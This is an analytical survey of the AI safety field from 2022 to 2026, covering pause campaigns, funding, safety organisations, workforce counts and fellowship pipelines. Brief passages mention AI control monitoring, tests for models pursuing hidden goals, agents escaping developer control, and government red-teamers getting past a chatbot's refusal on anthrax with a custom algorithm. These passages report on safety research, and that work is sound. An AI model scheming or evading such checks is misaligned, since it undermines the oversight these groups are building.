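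Many pause advocates also like technology. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer interviewed in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, started studying biology because she wanted to "cure death". She now thinks AI could cause extinction within two years, and has suspended her astrophysics degree to campaign. She sees AI's potential but wants safeguards. Her hopes for technology are similar to those of the Singularity Institute's founders.

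PauseAI's leaders know that they might lose control of their message. They worry that people will see them as Luddites, and they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence. Local groups must accept a code of conduct and can lose the right to use PauseAI's name. PauseAI has also run a campaign about unemployment to reach people who don't yet worry about extinction. This is a sensible way to find recruits, but some of them may care only about jobs.

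The coalition also disagrees about party politics. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) advises the AI safety community to join the left's fight against corporate power. Its author, who managed New York mayor Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign, argues that any rule that seriously reduces the risk of extinction will also reduce the companies' profits, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can be an ally. That is a good reason to distrust company lobbyists, but a rule that cuts profits doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Keeping chatbots out of schools, for example, would cost the companies money without changing what they train. The conservative and religious groups behind the March declaration may also be reluctant to join a movement that describes itself as part of the populist left.

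Other critics of AI find the fear of extinction ridiculous. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that ignores the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and instead funds young graduates and bloggers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones at people. Greenwood wants experienced experts to regulate AI through the usual slow process. A pause advocate could support many of the resulting rules, but would struggle to work with someone who ridicules the fear of extinction.

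### Why many alignment researchers kept away

Some alignment researchers avoided the campaigns because they disagreed with MIRI about the danger, and others avoided them because they feared the campaigns would backfire. In a forum discussion of *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, one commenter called PauseAI "likely to be net-negative", meaning it would probably do more harm than good.

In 2023 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, worried about what a pause movement would do to the people in it. He agreed that AI should develop more slowly, and thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. Alignment research had attracted people who were curious about a problem and enjoyed working on it, but he feared that a movement organised around stopping AI might become gloomy and preoccupied with signs of loyalty, such as refusing to pay for ChatGPT.

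His greatest concern was that activists would turn against useful alignment research because it might help companies look responsible. He compared this to environmentalists who oppose nuclear power or carbon capture because these technologies might make people feel better without solving the real problem. Such a movement might not notice if alignment research were succeeding, or might try to stop it.

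Ngo's critics replied that people can campaign for a pause and still judge each piece of research on its merits. One argued that the comparison with environmentalists supported campaigning, because they had built broad coalitions and helped to move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo accepted that climate campaigners had done well at this, but thought money would speed up alignment less than it had clean technology, because progress in alignment is harder to measure.

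PauseAI has not become the movement Ngo feared, since its leaders describe alignment researchers as part of the same effort. The broader coalition is closer to that movement, because people who object to AI companies in general have little reason to care whether one of those companies has made its models more honest.

Researchers also feared that AI safety would become a partisan issue. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) replies that a popular cause usually helps the politicians who take it up and isn't damaged by them. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed a company's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users praised him. Trump backed down over tariffs after intense criticism from his opponents, because the tariffs were unpopular. These examples show that partisan pressure can work, but they were chosen to support the point, and American voters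 have split sharply by party over climate change even though many measures against it are popular.

Some people worried about AI risk have changed their minds about involving the public. In 2017 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours warned that public advocacy could easily do harm. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that the public could have a larger effect than the AI companies. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want more careful development, but AI isn't yet one of their most important concerns. He also thinks a determined American government could stop the race fairly easily, since only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines.

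In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) complains that her colleagues still treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that would be dangerous to wake. They also worry that rules will be badly designed and that a halt might never end. Grace compares them to someone on fire who won't let her put it out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that too much regulation would do far less damage than too little, and that people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could be so useful.

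Grace has since proposed her own group, Firebell. The plan in *Memo* (Grace, 2026) is for members to endorse a short statement that AI is an emergency, then publicise it by writing to friends, lobbying politicians or ringing bells. Using a single statement is meant to keep the message from changing over time, which might reassure researchers who share Ngo's worry.

### The organisers' complaint about money

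Grassroots organisers think AI safety donors have neglected them. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, writes that their groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates wants money within weeks, because the time to slow AI down is probably short and it takes months to turn a donation into trained organisers. Groups that always lack money also learn to plan small, and may miss a chance to act when public attention suddenly rises.

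Gates, who founded Humans in Control in January 2026, has an interest in the matter. According to *Announcing Humans in Control*, the group wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election and eventually to achieve a verifiable international agreement. But the complaint is consistent with the funding figures. Over three years, PauseAI spent about 4% of what Public First spent on Alex Bores's unsuccessful primary campaign. In mid-2026 PauseAI expected to run out of money in October, and said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned.

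Donors had some reasons for caution. Until 2026 PauseAI could not count how many people took part in its campaigns, so it had little evidence of what donations achieved. Some readers of its appeal also wanted a fuller account of its history with PauseAI US. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, is more than 80% confident that ten times the money would produce a large, effective movement in under two years. Nobody has tested this, because no donor has given a grassroots campaign against AI nearly as much money as alignment research receives.

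## 2022–2026: The organisations, their aims and their numbers

Far more jobs in reducing the danger from AI are in research and policy than in campaigning. The fullest count of the field listed about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Only 45 worked at PauseAI, ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which all want governments to halt or ban some AI development. That figure may be too high, because the count gives PauseAI 20 full-time workers, though PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years.

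### Safety teams at the AI companies

Some of the largest safety teams work inside the frontier AI companies, which fund them with money from customers and investors. Olson (2026) found about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

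The summary notes that "safety" has no clear definition here and could cover both someone who studies deception in models and someone who bans abusive users. The 2025 count of the field tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety research, and it put OpenAI's team at 15 people. Most of the companies' staff clearly work on other things, but Olson's figure is a poor measure of how many people work on alignment.

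Many researchers join a company because they want to study the newest models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that people feel their work is less relevant without access to these models. Some company employees say they have little more access than academics do.

In return, the company decides what its researchers may publish. DeepMind and OpenAI became much stricter about this from around 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers mostly for how they would look. Researchers then avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests a problem for anyone who relies on the companies' published safety research, because outsiders can't tell which studies researchers chose not to start.

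Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies know their own systems better than any regulator, but they have little reason to agree on a standard that would stop them from releasing a profitable model.

### METR and other independent groups

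METR, a nonprofit whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, checks on AI companies from outside. It says it studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are "on track to lose control of them". It began by measuring what agents can do on a computer, from making small edits to a program to carrying out AI research alone. It has since started to study whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice and stop them.

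METR's *Why donate?* lists its recent work, including a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might start operating outside their developers' control. METR also ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers and found that they consistently overestimate how much AI tools help them.

METR's funding comes mostly from donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme based at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the frontier ones.

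AI companies give METR free use of their models, which it needs for its research. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop co-operating, though governments could prevent this by requiring companies to give independent testers access. METR also competes with the AI companies for staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that rising pay at these companies makes recruitment depend partly on fundraising, and that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

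Other independent groups specialise in particular problems. Redwood Research works on AI control, safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. For example, a weaker but more trustworthy model might read every program that a stronger one writes and send the suspicious ones to a person. Apollo Research tests whether models pursue hidden goals while appearing to co-operate. FAR.AI looks for ways to make AI systems fail. Most such groups depend on donors who fear advanced AI, because American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research.

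### Universities and governments

Many academics avoided alignment for years. Krueger says most of them considered it "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students.

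The 2025 count includes Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and groups at Stanford, MIT and Cambridge. Donors from the movement pay for some of this work. Universities can't match the companies' equipment or pay. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and a typical computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Universities do offer more freedom to choose a topic. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which had been at Oxford since 2005, closed in 2024.

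The British government's AI Security Institute is one of the largest safety organisations outside the AI companies. It says it exists to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused to list the ingredients, they turned to a custom algorithm.

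Other countries have begun to copy the institute. Ministers are more likely to listen to it than to a nonprofit, but it also has to follow their priorities. When the government refocused it on security and crime in 2025, it gave up research on bias and freedom of speech, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Critics who say that AI safety neglects present harms could fairly cite this, although the government made the decision.

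### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) said it was committed to "advancing research and developing technical solutions for safe-by-design AI systems". Its main project, Scientist AI, would learn to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, but would not act or pursue goals of its own. It could help scientists or check what other AI systems do. For example, it might estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, so that people could block it if the risk was too high.

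This resembles Holden Karnofsky's suggestion in 2012 that engineers could build AI systems as passive tools. But a person could ask such a system for a plan and then give the plan to a program that carries it out. LawZero can reply that it wants to supervise agents, which doesn't require everyone to stop building them. But the supervisor would then have to predict the effects of actions chosen by agents that may be more capable than it is. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year because his research pointed to a technical solution.

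LawZero's first donors included Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, and the Gates Foundation joined them later. In September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). It will use the money to open an office in Berlin and obtain computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). At its launch, LawZero said that being a nonprofit would protect it from "market and government pressures". Public money makes it less dependent on the movement's usual donors, but the two governments can now put pressure on it by threatening to withdraw their funding.

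### Donors, offices and forums

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still the largest private donor to AI safety, and probably supplies well over half of all charitable money for the field. According to Transformer, which it funds, it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It doesn't fund some kinds of project because of the position it wants to keep in public debate, and those projects have few other places to apply.

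A shortage of grantmakers makes this worse. By one estimate from 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some grantmakers say they leave good projects unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. Foundations are hiring, and Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. The recruits are often young, and critics complain that few of those who fund policy work have ever tried to change a law.

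Many people from these organisations also share offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. Online, they meet on LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Even researchers with jobs in alignment must win "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

### Counting the field

According to a 2022 estimate, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on other AI safety work, such as policy and advocacy. The same author's count for September 2025 was about 600 and 500. If both counts are right, the technical workforce grew by about 26% a year over three years, and the rest by about 71%.

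The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed the size of each from its website, LinkedIn and its published work. Comparing some of the guesses with other figures gives an idea of how rough they are:

| Organisation | Workers in the 2025 count | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 technical, 10 on governance | About 200 "safety" staff in 2026, by Olson's wider definition |
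| Google DeepMind | 30 technical, 10 on governance | Over 40 on the safety team, according to a commenter |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley | 10 | About 18, according to a member |
| LawZero | 10 | Over 15 researchers at its launch |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 technical, 25 other | Over 100 technical staff |
| Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | 25 | Perhaps a quarter of them, according to an employee |

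Most of these guesses are too low, and the list also leaves out many people, including Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety but don't belong to an organisation with that label. It might also miss people who split their time evenly between safety and making models better at coding. One reader noticed that the author keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years, and estimated that the true total might be 50–100% higher. But the count also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study present harms.

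The author also fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025. They show growth of about 21% a year for technical workers and 30% for the others, which is slower than the two totals imply. This is partly because the curves cover a longer period. The author also assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which inflates the early figures and makes later growth look too slow. The estimate for 2010 is 50 people in the whole field, including 30 safety researchers at DeepMind, which was founded that year. Someone who was in the field in 2015 remembers at most 30 people even then.

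However, the 26% and 71% growth rates are probably too high, because the author found more organisations the second time. On the 2025 list, technical groups that already existed at the end of 2022 have about 400 workers, and newer groups bring the total to about 620. Counting only the new groups as growth gives 15% a year. This leaves out any hiring by the older groups, so the true rate for technical work is probably between 15% and 26%. The fivefold rise in other work is even less certain. Nearly 300 of those 500 people work at organisations that existed in 2022, when the author counted only 100 people in total. Some of these organisations have grown, but the first list probably missed others.

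Whichever rate is right, the companies have grown faster. OpenAI alone went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. It is hard to say how many safety researchers would be enough, because some problems take far more people than others. NASA and its contractors needed about 400,000 people to reach the Moon, while Newton worked out gravitation mostly by himself.

Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. In the spring, a review of the field's hiring problems listed one among the figures somebody should produce.

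### The clusters

The 1,100 people on the list don't all have the same plan. In 2026 some leaders of the field met at a private summit, and one critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with one intellectual cluster. The critic named this cluster after effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation and Oxford's Trajan House, and thought it accounted for only about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter listed five more clusters: MIRI, the pause advocates, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a loosely defined group that studies society and systems of many AIs.

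These groups disagree about whether to race. People at Anthropic are more willing to compete at the frontier than effective altruists are, while MIRI and the pause advocates want everyone to stop. MIRI relies mainly on a theoretical argument that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Pause advocates may think only that the risk is too high, and they put more faith in public pressure than MIRI does.

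Academic researchers often disagree with others in the alignment community about what counts as evidence. They expect experiments and published papers, and distrust long chains of reasoning about machines that don't exist. Krueger has warned people on LessWrong that their unsupported claims make some established academics see them as being on "mount stupid", the stage at which a beginner is most confident. MIRI would answer that nobody can run the decisive experiment safely, because it would mean building a superintelligence.

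Most alignment research studies whether a single AI system will do what its makers intend. The social and political cluster covers dangers that better training of each model wouldn't prevent. For example, a perfectly obedient system could still help a general seize power, and many individually harmless systems could cause a disaster by competing with one another.

These clusters overlap, and a researcher may work at a university, take money from Coefficient Giving and support a pause. The complaint about the summit still matters, because its guests can easily appear to speak for the whole field. The commenter who listed the other clusters was less worried about the guest list, and suggested checking whether it included each cluster's strongest critics of the majority view. The commenter guessed that the summit had done moderately well by that standard. One attendee thought about two and a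 half of the five other clusters were decently represented.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics camp. They started with 102,329 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model judged relevant. They classed papers with only safety terms as pure safety and papers with only ethics terms as pure ethics. They sorted authors in the same way, then linked co-authors.

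Of the collaborations that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure of 83.1% is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts in each camp's figure but only once in the overall one. For every collaboration between the camps, the two percentages imply about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83%, are within a camp. This matches the overall figure without including authors who had used both vocabularies, so that figure must exclude them, and they make up 51% of the authors in the network.

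The result therefore describes only people who had already kept to one side. They do prefer to work with their own camp, since choosing partners at random would give a figure of about 50%. But the study doesn't show that four-fifths of all collaborations are within one camp.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps from co-author to co-author separate safety authors from ethics authors. Five steps connect 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, so the two groups are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance.

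They also argue that a few people hold the two fields together, because 58% of the shortest routes between them pass through the top 1% of authors. That share fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. These results are less alarming than they sound, because 52.9% of the routes still passed through the top 1% when the labels were shuffled. Most of the effect therefore comes from a few very prolific authors who connect everybody. The fall to zero was inevitable, since the top 1% is only about 46 people and all of them were among the 100 removed.

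Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference sessions and shared tests to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. One test might check whether a model resists attempts to trick it and treats different groups of people fairly. They think safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help ethicists find the source of its biases. An engineer could start on that work without taking a position on whether AI will cause human extinction.

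The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the alignment community publishes much of its work. It therefore covers the safety researchers who go to academic conferences and provides little information about the more isolated ones.

### What isolation costs and what it buys

Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues. Their main reasons were that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, that they were too busy, and that "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

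They have good reasons to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like "three years in the rest of the world". A doctorate can take six years, which is too long for someone who expects AGI in two. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because overworked academics do it unpaid and some use a chatbot to do it for them. Machine-learning researchers in general now post papers online before any review, so alignment researchers are not unusual in doing so.

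The organisations are more unusual in how often the same people fund, hire and judge one another. Alex Altair, who recently chose applicants for a small research group, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Christiano, now head of safety at an American government centre for AI standards, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources mostly thought people handled such connections in good faith, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a group won a grant because of its work or its friends.

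Many newcomers to alignment research took up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on the opinions of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. Researchers who had studied language models for years complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. A reviewer from outside the community would probably have recognised those methods. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its interpretability work, which shows that researchers in the field can change their priorities.

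Some researchers have a similar worry about studies of scheming, where an AI system pursues a hidden goal. They compare these studies to experiments of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the animals' signs. A small group of people who already expect AI to turn against its makers may likewise read too much into a chatbot's strange answer. Isolation is particularly risky here because almost everyone who checks the result shares that expectation. The critics want better evidence because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

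Pressure to conform can make this worse. Richard Ngo, quoted in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, said the AI safety community had made taking AGI seriously "a prerequisite for being a serious and good person". He thought many people at Anthropic, some at OpenAI and a few at DeepMind saw things this way. Where that is true, a colleague who doubts AGI is near may seem irresponsible as well as wrong, and may keep quiet.

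Working fast does not require any of this. A group can post a result the day it is ready and pay a sceptic from another field to look for flaws in it the following week. Donors could require this kind of review for the most important studies, and it would cost little compared with the salaries they already pay. The community also depends less on its own members than it did in 2022, because governments now employ safety researchers and many university students want to join them.

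Friendships will be harder to change. According to Transformer, almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier AI company. A researcher who decides the companies should stop therefore has to tell some of those people they should quit.

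## 2022–2026: How newcomers are recruited

Many of these friendships begin in the courses and fellowships that bring newcomers into AI safety. In 2026 a newcomer might watch a video, take a free online course, spend five weeks in London learning to build and examine AI models, and then work for three months under an experienced researcher before looking for a job. Few people take every step. Of 647 current and former fellows on nine of the more advanced programmes, only about 12% had done another fellowship first.

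### First contact

80,000 Hours now makes videos as well as written guides. After one about Sam Altman and OpenAI, it directs viewers to *What should you do next?*, where it asks whether they work at a frontier AI company, have political or public influence, or have professional skills that could affect how people build and use AI. It then offers them individual advice. One person it quotes says an adviser introduced them to the chief of staff at SaferAI, another organisation in the field, and that they had a job there within weeks.

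Other newcomers hear about the danger from someone they know. Robert Wiblin's November 2026 list of ways to help without changing jobs starts with talking candidly to friends, family and colleagues. One reason he gives is that one of them may go on to work on the problem full-time.

Student groups offer a longer introduction. In 2021 organisers at the University of Cambridge ran an online programme for 168 people, most of them outside Britain. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours, then met in groups of about five to discuss the reading for an hour and a half. They could finish with a four-week project of their own.

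### The introductory course

The Cambridge reading groups grew into BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken its courses. BlueDot has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. Beginners can start with a 90-minute BlueDot course.

BlueDot's early alignment course was easy to get into. In 2022 BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, or 76%. The course cost BlueDot about £440 per student. Its stated aims were to teach people about alignment, motivate them to work in the field and help them find ways to contribute.

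### Where the 37% figure comes from

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which also appeared on LessWrong in June 2024 as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), reports that 123 people from the 2022 class were working roughly full-time on AI safety. BlueDot searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, and sent out a survey in January 2024. People often cite the report as evidence that these courses work, saying that 37% of the class now have full-time jobs in AI safety, but dividing 123 by the 342 offers gives 36%.

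BlueDot offered all 342 people a place, but they did not necessarily take the course. In 2022 BlueDot had no reliable record of who came to the sessions or did the reading, so it couldn't compare those who finished with those who dropped out to help test whether the course made a difference. It also published nothing about the 108 applicants it turned down. If a quarter of them had found jobs in AI safety anyway, the 36% would be much weaker evidence that the course helped.

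The count could be wrong in either direction. Someone who works on AI safety but has little online presence and ignored the survey would have counted as a failure. On the other hand, BlueDot looked for signs of "AI safety-motivated work" and didn't list employers, so readers can't tell how many of the 123 work at AI companies or what they do there.

BlueDot was fairly careful about how much credit it took. Of the 123 people, 18 already worked in AI safety when they applied. Another 85 had said they wanted to, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course.

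So the course may have brought in up to 20 people, about 6% of those with offers. At £440 for each of 342 places, 20 recruits would have cost roughly £7,500 each. That would be very cheap if they are doing useful work, and it is a better argument for the course than the 37%. BlueDot says it has improved its courses since then. It also now records attendance, so it should be able to produce better evidence about later classes.

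### Technical training

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is for people who can already program, and it covers their travel, accommodation and meals. Its eighth course ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. ARENA selected 35 of the 571 applicants (6%) after a coding test and interviews. Eight of them couldn't come, 27 started, and one left partway through. (ARENA's summary mentions 30 offers, but 35 fits the attendance figures.)

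In ARENA's optional first week, participants review the basics of neural networks. They then spend a week each on looking inside language models, training systems by trial and error, and writing tests for dangerous behaviour, and finish with a project. Participants estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken almost ten weeks. One said that ARENA's main benefit was providing the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen".

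On the last day, six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, all secured before the course began. Another six were applying for a particular job, and two of these applications had come about through ARENA or the shared office where it takes place. Thirteen more were applying or planned to, and one was going into a neighbouring field. The two applications are the course's only clear effect on employment so far, though the last day is too early to judge it.

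Twelve of the participants had doctorates or were working towards them, and eight had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Someone who applies to ARENA straight after a BlueDot course is competing with people this experienced.

### Mentored fellowships

Fellows do a research project under someone established in the field. The best-known programme is MATS, which works mostly from Berkeley and London. In summer 2026 MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. About three-quarters of its fellows continue for another six to twelve months with full funding. Since autumn 2026 MATS has run three cohorts a year.

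| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Applicants accepted | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | About 5% | 80% of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 | | 90% of alumni have gone into AI safety or security |
| Astra, Berkeley | Five months | $8,400 a month | | |
| Anthropic Fellows | | $2,100 a week | About 1.6% | Over 40% hired full-time |

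The outcomes for MATS and LASR Labs come from their own advertisements. The acceptance rate at Anthropic, which had over 2,000 applicants, comes from an online guide quoted in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). The same guide gives acceptance rates of 3–10% for most selective full-time programmes and nearly 20% for part-time remote ones. Anthropic's pay and hiring rate are less certain because they come from *AI Safety Training Programs* on Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site.

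Anthropic also advertises a paid residency of six weeks to six months, for technical leaders who are already established elsewhere.

### From 2,200 applicants to a job

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to its published account of the selection. A language model rejected applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest. Mentors read around 600 of the applications, and MATS made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants.

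It is too soon to know what became of the summer fellows. MATS often advertises that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but according to another MATS announcement, this figure covers only those who graduated before 2025. If the same share of the 2026 fellows go on to work in the field, that will be about 96 of the 120, or 4% of everyone who applied.

MATS followed up 36 fellows from its extension programme in 2024. Five months later, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. MATS also found that 33% were doing independent research, which usually means living on grants, so newcomers can spend a year or two on temporary funding.

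MATS surveyed its alumni in late 2025, but its table of results by cohort doesn't show how many went to companies and how many to nonprofits. The table implies that 101 of 106 people were at AI safety organisations and 86 were at frontier AI companies, so at least 81 must appear under both headings. Perhaps someone on Anthropic's alignment team counts as both. MATS says the survey attracted its more successful alumni, so it treats the results as an upper limit on its impact.

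When alumni described how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills make a person more useful in any job, but a CV or a reference partly helps them get a job ahead of someone else who might have done it nearly as well, so the field gains less from a fellowship than the alumni do.

### Grants and longer posts

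Fellows who don't find a job straight away can apply for more funding. BlueDot gives $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field, and similar sums to people starting a project. MATS runs a residency for researchers with their own long-term plans. It lasts six months to two years, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and takes up to 30 people a year.

In the study of 647 fellows, 11% had gone on to another fellowship instead. This may be a sensible way to get six months of supervision rather than three, or a sign that they couldn't find anything permanent.

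### How the path shapes the choice of work

At each stage of this path, research is easier to learn about and get paid for than campaigning, though newcomers don't have to promise not to campaign.

Richard Ngo, who designed BlueDot's 2022 curriculum, later worried about what a pause movement might become. He also wanted AI to develop more slowly, so his worry doesn't show that the course was hostile to a pause. ARENA is a programming course, so its timetable naturally contains nothing on whether companies should stop. But this means participants spend all five weeks practising the skills of alignment research, without learning how to persuade a politician or run a meeting.

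Newcomers also learn from people who work at AI companies. Of the eight guest speakers ARENA named in 2026, three worked at Google DeepMind and one at Meta. Participants said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner in the shared office. MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and several independent research groups. The list doesn't include PauseAI, StopAI or ControlAI, but it does include the AI Futures Project, which has proposed an international pause.

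One researcher worries that apprenticeships of this kind make newcomers think alike. He cites a theorem by the social scientist Scott Page, which says that

error of the group's average = average error of its members − how much they disagree,

where all three are squared distances. Suppose that AI will be able to do a certain job in five years. If two people guess three years and seven years, each is wrong by two, but their average is exactly right. If both guess three because they had the same mentor, each is wrong by the same amount as before and so is the average. The theorem doesn't favour disagreement at any price, because people who know less may disagree more and also be further from the truth. It does mean that a hundred fellows who share a mentor's mistake can't correct it by comparing notes.

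Money probably has the largest effect. One MATS cohort receives 120 stipends of $15,000, or $1.8 million, which is more than three times PauseAI's total spending in its first three years. A graduate who needs an income can do alignment research full-time for a summer, but would usually have to fit campaigning around a job.

### How campaigns take in volunteers

PauseAI gets about 200 volunteer applications a month, roughly as many in a year as MATS got for that summer. It has much less reason than MATS to be selective, because almost anyone can help by joining a march or emailing a politician. A MATS mentor can supervise only a few fellows, and a weak fellow takes up the mentor's time.

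A volunteer can also be useful on the first day, but there are few paid jobs to move up to later. 80,000 Hours describes one such job, the organising director, who recruits and manages volunteers, plans protests and builds local chapters. It has heard that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to fill such posts because nobody has set up a training route like the one for researchers. It suggests that people without experience spend a year working for a legislator, lobbying or campaigning on another subject.

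This difference tends to reinforce itself. A funder hiring ten alignment researchers can choose from hundreds of people with mentors' references and published papers, but someone who wants ten organisers has to look in trade unions and election campaigns, where fewer people have thought about superintelligence. In his November list, Wiblin also treats campaigning as something for people who can't change jobs. He calls switching to the issue full-time "fantastic" but says most people can't, then recommends speaking out, posting on social media and contacting representatives.

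### Do fellowships train staff for the AI companies?

Critics say that the fellowships serve as internships for the companies that create the danger. This is partly true. Donors such as Coefficient Giving, which funds ARENA, pay for much of the training, and the companies supply many of the mentors and hire some of the graduates. cleverhack's map says the MATS programme "frequently converts into lab roles", and presents this as an attraction.

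The main uncertainty is what the graduates do at frontier companies. The person who studied the 647 fellows estimated that 4.5%, about 30 people, worked at these companies outside the safety teams. The estimate was quick and relied partly on judgement. If it is roughly right, the fellowships add little to the companies' thousands of engineers. But it excludes fellows on safety teams, and someone who thinks those teams mainly help a company look responsible would count them too.

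ARENA teaches skills that are equally useful for making models more powerful. Its main safeguard against graduates using them that way is to prefer applicants who seem likely to work on safety, and to advertise mostly where such people will see it. This should help, but graduates' intentions can change when a company offers several times the salary of a nonprofit.

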